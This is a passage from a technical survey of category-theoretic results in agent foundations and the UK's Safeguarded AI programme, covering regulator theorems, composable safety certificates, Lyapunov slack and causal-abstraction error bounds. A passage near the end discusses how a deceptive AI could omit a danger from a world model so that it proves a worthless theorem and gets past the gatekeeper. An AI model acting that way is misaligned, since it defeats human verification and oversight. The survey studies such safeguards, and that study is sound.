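Under this definition, every deterministic machine has consistent beliefs about every environment we could connect it to. We can start the two in any states and let $R$ contain all the pairs of states they go through. The system never leaves $R$, so $\psi$ is consistent, and $\psi(x)$ is just a list of the environment states that occur with $x$. The only real restriction is that $R$ must lie inside $G$, which means that the agent succeeds, and we had already assumed that.

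Virgo and colleagues accept that some models are trivial, such as that of a doorstop, which has only one state and so can have only one belief, the whole set $R$. A detective who eliminates suspects, by contrast, has beliefs that change with the evidence. In their view, any theorem of the form "every good regulator has a model" must account for both cases. They suggest that a model is less trivial the more closely an agent is intertwined with its environment, but they have not yet defined this precisely. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they do not conclude that designers should begin by building a model.

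They also hold that beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system, although the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. This is a reasonable position in the philosophy of mind, but it doesn't help with inspection. Calculating $\psi$ requires knowing the environment and the set $R$. An engineer who opened the thermostat would find only whether it was on or off, and someone who already knew $R$ would learn nothing from $\psi$. Wentworth's theorem also leaves the encoding open, but it rules out some memories. A greenhouse controller that keeps no record of the north wind can't be optimal if the price may be 4.

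In agent foundations, the main interest has been in selection theorems, which would show that selecting for certain behaviour produces a certain internal structure. *seven ways to improve the internal model principle* concludes that the principle isn't yet a useful selection theorem, because its conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for behaving like an agent. The theorem by Virgo and colleagues covers only deterministic systems in discrete time, and they say that extending it to random ones is not obvious. They hope that their work will provide a foundation for extracting world models from agents trained on several tasks, but no such application has turned up. A later paper, *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), restates their theorem and applies it to observers in hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two nodes.

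The step from the internal model principle to beliefs gets grade 3. Baltieri and colleagues take a theorem about controllers, apply a general construction that turns models into interpretations, and obtain a theorem about beliefs. No one has used Garrabrant's dictionary or Armstrong's functor to transfer a theorem in this way. But the transferred theorem is weak because it describes reasoners that ignore what they observe, and the construction has a one-line proof without categories.

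Interpretation maps themselves get grade 2 because they give Bayesian belief a counterpart in the theory of machines. Category theory helped in discovering them, since the 2021 paper drew on Bart Jacobs's categorical treatment of priors that keep their form when updated. The theorem for embodied agents and Wentworth's repair get no grade because their proofs don't need categories. Wentworth's is still the most useful of these results for working out what a system must store.

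## Composing safety guarantees: the Safeguarded AI programme

The regulator theorems concern what a controller must store. Engineers can also seek a proof that a controller behaves safely without considering its internals. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to obtain such proofs for AI systems. It pays many British category theorists to supply part of the mathematics.

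### The gatekeeper

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes the original plan, which was to bound an AI system's risk for every plausible starting condition in the place where the system will work. A "gatekeeper" would allow deployment only after a proof of this bound had passed a check. Developers usually test a system on a finite set of questions or ask experts to provoke bad behaviour, which can reveal problems but can't rule them out.

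*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) names three components of such an approach. A world model describes the system's surroundings mathematically, a safety specification defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the world model. One of Dalrymple's sample specifications requires the system to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. AI systems may help to write the models and search for proofs. Proofs are often hard to find but easy to check, so people need to trust only the checker, the model and the specification.

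In November 2025, the programme cancelled its £18 million machine-learning part. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain many of the skills he wanted to fund anyway. The money went to tools for modelling and verification. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned funding round for physical systems such as power grids and turned to cybersecurity, where it now funds eight projects with £22 million. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became technical adviser. Ammann's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, and it ends in late 2027.

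The category theorists' part of the programme survived these changes. Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI* notice offered up to £3.5 million for the first year of theory, with 10 to 16 awards expected. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* pages list 22 funded theory teams, nine of which have terms from category theory in their project titles. The theory teams' task is to define languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and proof certificates. Ammann describes "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" as the programme's bet for making different modelling languages work together.

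### A guarantee for two parts

Suppose a hospital draws power from a grid. One engineer may model the currents with differential equations, another the patients with probabilities, and a third the control software with discrete states. The systems they model also affect each other. In Dalrymple's example, a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity. Checking every joint state quickly becomes impossible, since 50 parts with four states each have about $10^{30}$ of them. It would be much easier to check each part separately and derive a guarantee for the whole.

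However, few parts are safe in all surroundings. Assume-guarantee reasoning, a method that the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced, therefore gives each part an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, put this method into categorical form. Their simplest systems are Moore machines, which have a function $u$ that turns a state and an input into the next state, and a function $v$ that turns a state into an output. A certificate consists of a set of safe states $\varphi$, an assumption $\alpha$ and a guarantee $\gamma$ such that

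$$\varphi(s) \wedge \alpha(a) \Rightarrow \varphi(u(s,a)), \qquad \varphi(s) \Rightarrow \gamma(v(s)).$$

If the machine is in a safe state and its input meets the assumption, the next state is also safe. In every safe state, the output meets the guarantee.

For example, let a substation supply a hospital that has a battery. Each hour the substation delivers $m$ units of power, and the hospital uses $d$:

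| | Substation | Hospital battery |
|---|---|---|
| State | Current delivery $s$ | Charge $b$ |
| Next state | $8 - a$, where $a$ is the neighbourhood's use | $b + m - d$, but at most 10 |
| Output | $m = s$ | $b$ |
| Safe states | $s \ge 5$ | $b \ge 2$ |
| Assumption | $a \le 3$ | $m \ge 5$ and $d \le 5$ |
| Guarantee | $m \ge 5$ | $b \ge 2$ |

Both certificates are correct. If the neighbourhood uses at most 3, the next delivery is at least 5, and a battery that receives at least as much as it gives out doesn't lose charge.

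To combine the certificates, we must also check the wiring. The parts' guarantees, together with the assumptions about the outside world, must imply every part's assumption. The parts' guarantees must also imply the guarantee we want for the whole. Here the outside assumptions are $a \le 3$ and $d \le 5$, and the substation's guarantee $m \ge 5$ is exactly what the battery needs. If both parts are safe now, both guarantees hold, so both assumptions hold, and both parts are safe an hour later. Repeating the argument shows that the battery never falls below 2.

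Now suppose the substation's certificate assumes only $a \le 4$ and guarantees only $m \ge 4$, with $s \ge 4$ as its safe states. This certificate is also correct, but $m \ge 4$ doesn't imply $m \ge 5$, which the battery's certificate assumes, so the wiring check fails. If the neighbourhood uses 4 units an hour and the hospital 5, a battery that starts at 2 falls to 1 after an hour and to 0 after two. A failed wiring check removes the proof of safety but doesn't always lead to harm, since the neighbourhood might never use more than 3 units an hour.

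Mismatches like this are especially likely when the parts use different mathematics. A grid model might guarantee an average delivery of 5 units over a day, or at least 5 units with 99% probability, but neither guarantee implies 5 units every hour.

The rule also covers loops, in which each part relies on the other's guarantee. The argument avoids circularity because the output of a Moore machine depends only on its current state, so both guarantees hold before either part takes its next step.

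### Certificates as lenses

A Moore machine is a lens, like the policies in the section on open games. It sends outputs forward and uses inputs to update its state. A wiring diagram is also a lens, so connecting machines means composing lenses. Capucci and Myers observe that a certified machine is a lens too, in a category whose objects are sets with a chosen predicate. The rule for combining certificates then amounts to the fact that these lenses compose.

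They also give a rule for turning any certificate for a simplified model into one for the detailed system. The rule applies when a map from the detailed system to the simplified model respects inputs, outputs and dynamics. Under the new certificate, a detailed state is safe if its simplified version is.

Capucci and Myers use the framework of *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025) to cover other kinds of system. A *tangency* specifies the possible state spaces, the actions available after each observation, and what counts as a change of state. A change is a next state for an ordinary machine, a probability distribution over next states for a probabilistic one, and a velocity for a system described by a differential equation.

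Their general theorem is that the constructions that turn tangencies into lenses and Moore machines preserve fibrations. A fibration here is a systematic way to attach certificates to systems so that the certificates can be pulled back along maps. Attaching predicates to a tangency in a compatible way therefore gives both the wiring rule and the simplification rule without proving them again. The main text works this out in detail only for ordinary Moore machines, where the wiring rule has the short direct proof above.

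### Stability and slack

Capucci and Myers construct the application in the paper's title directly rather than deriving it from this general theorem, although its rules have the same form. It concerns systems with a resting point, such as a generator at its target speed. A Lyapunov function $\varphi$ measures the distance from this point and is zero only there. Engineers can prove stability without solving the equations by showing, roughly, that $\varphi$ decreases unless the inputs are large.

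Suppose two generators deviate from their target speeds by $x$ and $y$. Each deviation would die out on its own, but each generator also disturbs the other with strength $k$:

$$\dot x = -x + ky, \qquad \dot y = -y + kx.$$

With $x^2$ as the Lyapunov function of the first generator, we get

$$\frac{d}{dt}x^2 = 2x(-x+ky) \le -x^2 + k^2y^2.$$

The same holds for the second with $x$ and $y$ exchanged, and adding the two gives

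$$\frac{d}{dt}(x^2+y^2) \le -(1-k^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

The connection uses up a share $k^2$ of the generators' tendency to settle. Capucci and Myers call such a quantity *slack*, and slacks add when we compose lenses. If $k = 1/2$, three quarters of the tendency remain and the pair is stable. If $k = 2$, nothing remains, and $x + y$ grows exponentially, so the pair really is unstable even though each generator is safe on its own.

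Control theorists call conditions of this type small-gain conditions and have long had them without category theory. Capucci and Myers's example, a chain of two stable systems, also recasts a known result. (The printed calculation swaps the labels of two assumptions but works with the labels corrected.) Their contribution is to describe the safety of machines and the stability of differential equations with the same kind of certified lens. They leave to future work the software that would use this algebra to check actual models.

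### Errors in stages

A proof about a world model protects people only as far as the model is accurate. Engineers often simplify a model several times, so they need to know how the errors accumulate. Before the programme existed, *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) answered this question for causal models with finitely many variables and values.

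They define a transformation $f: M \to M'$ from a detailed model to a simpler one. It groups the detailed variables and gives rules for calculating each simple variable from its group and for carrying out each simple intervention in the detailed model. The choice of detailed intervention can be random. For example, "lower total cholesterol" might mean one of several diets that affect the two types of cholesterol differently.

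We can now predict the result of an intervention directly in $M'$, or carry it out in $M$ and translate the result. The error of $f$ is the largest difference between these predictions over all interventions. Rischel and Weichwald measure it by the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. They prove that for a second transformation $g: M' \to M''$,

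$$\mathrm{error}(g \circ f) \le \mathrm{error}(f) + \mathrm{error}(g).$$

To prove this, we compare the predictions of $M''$ and $M$ by way of $M'$. The step from $M''$ to $M'$ adds at most $\mathrm{error}(g)$. In the step from $M'$ to $M$, both predictions pass through the same translation. Processing two distributions in the same way never increases the distance between them, so this step adds at most $\mathrm{error}(f)$.

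The bound can fail for other measures. In one of the paper's examples, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room, and a modeller removes first one influence and then the other. For one setting of both machines, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how distributions differ, is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 for both together, which is more than their sum. The original model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above the lowest value, and the final one gives about 1%. (The paper prints 0.01%, which doesn't fit its own distributions.) With the Jensen–Shannon distance, the errors are 0.2 and 0.22, and the total is 0.37, which is less than their sum.

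The bound has two weaknesses for safety. It is useless after five steps with an error of 0.2 each, because it has then reached 1, which the distance never exceeds. It is also too coarse for rare disasters. With an error of 0.05, a harm could have a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the simple model, which would just meet a limit like Dalrymple's, and 1 in 200 in the detailed model, which is 50 times that limit.

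Researchers working on causal abstraction have taken up this approach. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) uses Rischel's definition of an abstraction and his measure of error to learn abstractions. The ideas have also reached interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. When Ardalan (2025) asked for a categorical view of causal abstraction in *CT for Mechanistic Interpretability*, another participant recommended Rischel and Weichwald's paper.

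Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, develop the exact case much further. Suppose we think a network adds three numbers by first adding two of them. If we set the relevant neurons to values that represent 7 and run the rest of the network, the answer should match what our explanation predicts after we set the first sum to 7. Lorenz and Tull express this as

$$\tau_Y \circ Q_L = Q_H \circ \tau_X,$$

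where $Q_L$ and $Q_H$ are corresponding questions about the network and the explanation, and the maps $\tau$ translate the network's values into the explanation's. This equation makes $\tau$ a natural transformation. It covers several definitions that researchers had proposed separately, and it led Lorenz and Tull to a stronger one that compares individual mechanisms as well as overall answers. They cite Rischel and Weichwald for the composition of errors. But no one seems to have used the additive bound to certify an explanation of a real network.

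### Hopes and objections

About 50 category theorists and software engineers from the programme met in Bristol in August 2025. In the discussion below Baez's report, *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, Capucci described their work as "next-gen control theory". He hoped it would help people run safety-critical processes more efficiently, especially electric grids, on which much of the ecological transition depends. He said that most of the ingredients already existed and the innovation was mostly in using them all at once.

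Baez had decided not to take part. He agreed that safeguards are on average a safer subject for category theorists than more powerful AI, but said that category theorists could also avoid AI altogether. His own work on epidemic models had helped inspire the theory of systems that the programme uses, so good intentions don't determine how mathematics is used. Capucci replied that no one can rule out harmful uses of work this abstract. He thought mathematicians should encourage good applications and be politically active, because retreating from applications would waste the resources society gives them. His reply fairly answers the demand for certainty, but it doesn't show that the benefits will outweigh the harm.

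A commenter called Alex raised the more technical objection that neural networks can be deceptive, so filtering their output may not be enough without a theory of what happens inside them. Baez answered that Dalrymple is designing the box, not the genie, and that the box releases only answers that pass its check. Dalrymple intends the box for systems that are too powerful to release but not so clever that no one could contain them.

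Baez's answer works for proofs, because a sound checker rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it. It works less well for world models and specifications, which AI systems are also supposed to help write. A deceptive system could leave a danger out of the model and then prove a true but worthless theorem. Ammann recognises that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on specifications and assumptions. She plans tools to help people audit these and to compare the model with incoming data while a system runs. She also lists the reliability of AI assistants as an open question.

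Dalrymple anticipated other doubts in his 2024 thesis, including whether anyone can specify real-world safety and whether verified systems could compete with ordinary ones. He hoped to answer both by demonstration, but the programme has dropped the machine-learning work and the larger round of physical applications that were meant to provide much of the evidence. Smaller projects continue. In one, the team interviewed more than 80 people about pharmaceutical supply chains and built models of those chains.

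### Software, notation and theorems

| Result | Type | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| CatColab, the Topos Institute's modelling software | Software | A way to build and share models, but no safety guarantee by itself |
| Wiring diagrams as lenses | Notation with exact rules | A precise account of how parts connect |
| Capucci and Myers's rules for certificates | Theorem | Safety of the whole model, if the parts and the wiring pass their checks |
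| Their rule for Lyapunov functions | Theorem | Stability of the whole model, if enough slack remains |
| Rischel and Weichwald's bound | Theorem from outside the programme | A limit on the error after several simplifications |

None of these is a guarantee about a working AI system, and no such guarantee based on the categorical theory has been found so far. The best precedent Ammann cites is a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by experts, even on a helicopter with people on board. The software included seL4, the core of an operating system, whose correctness proof doesn't use category theory.

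Certified lenses are grade 2 because they provide lens-theoretic counterparts to assumptions, guarantees and Lyapunov functions. The general theorem on tangencies could support grade 3 if someone used it to derive a composition rule for a kind of system that lacked one. For ordinary machines, the composition rule restates assume-guarantee reasoning.

Rischel and Weichwald's bound meets the definition of grade 4. Its statement doesn't need categories, they proved it using categories with distances between arrows, and researchers who study causal models wanted such a result. It fails the other check, because it follows in a few lines from the triangle inequality and a standard fact about processing distributions. Category theory still influenced the choice of definition, because Rischel and Weichwald required errors to compose as transformations do, which ruled out the more familiar Kullback–Leibler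 divergence.
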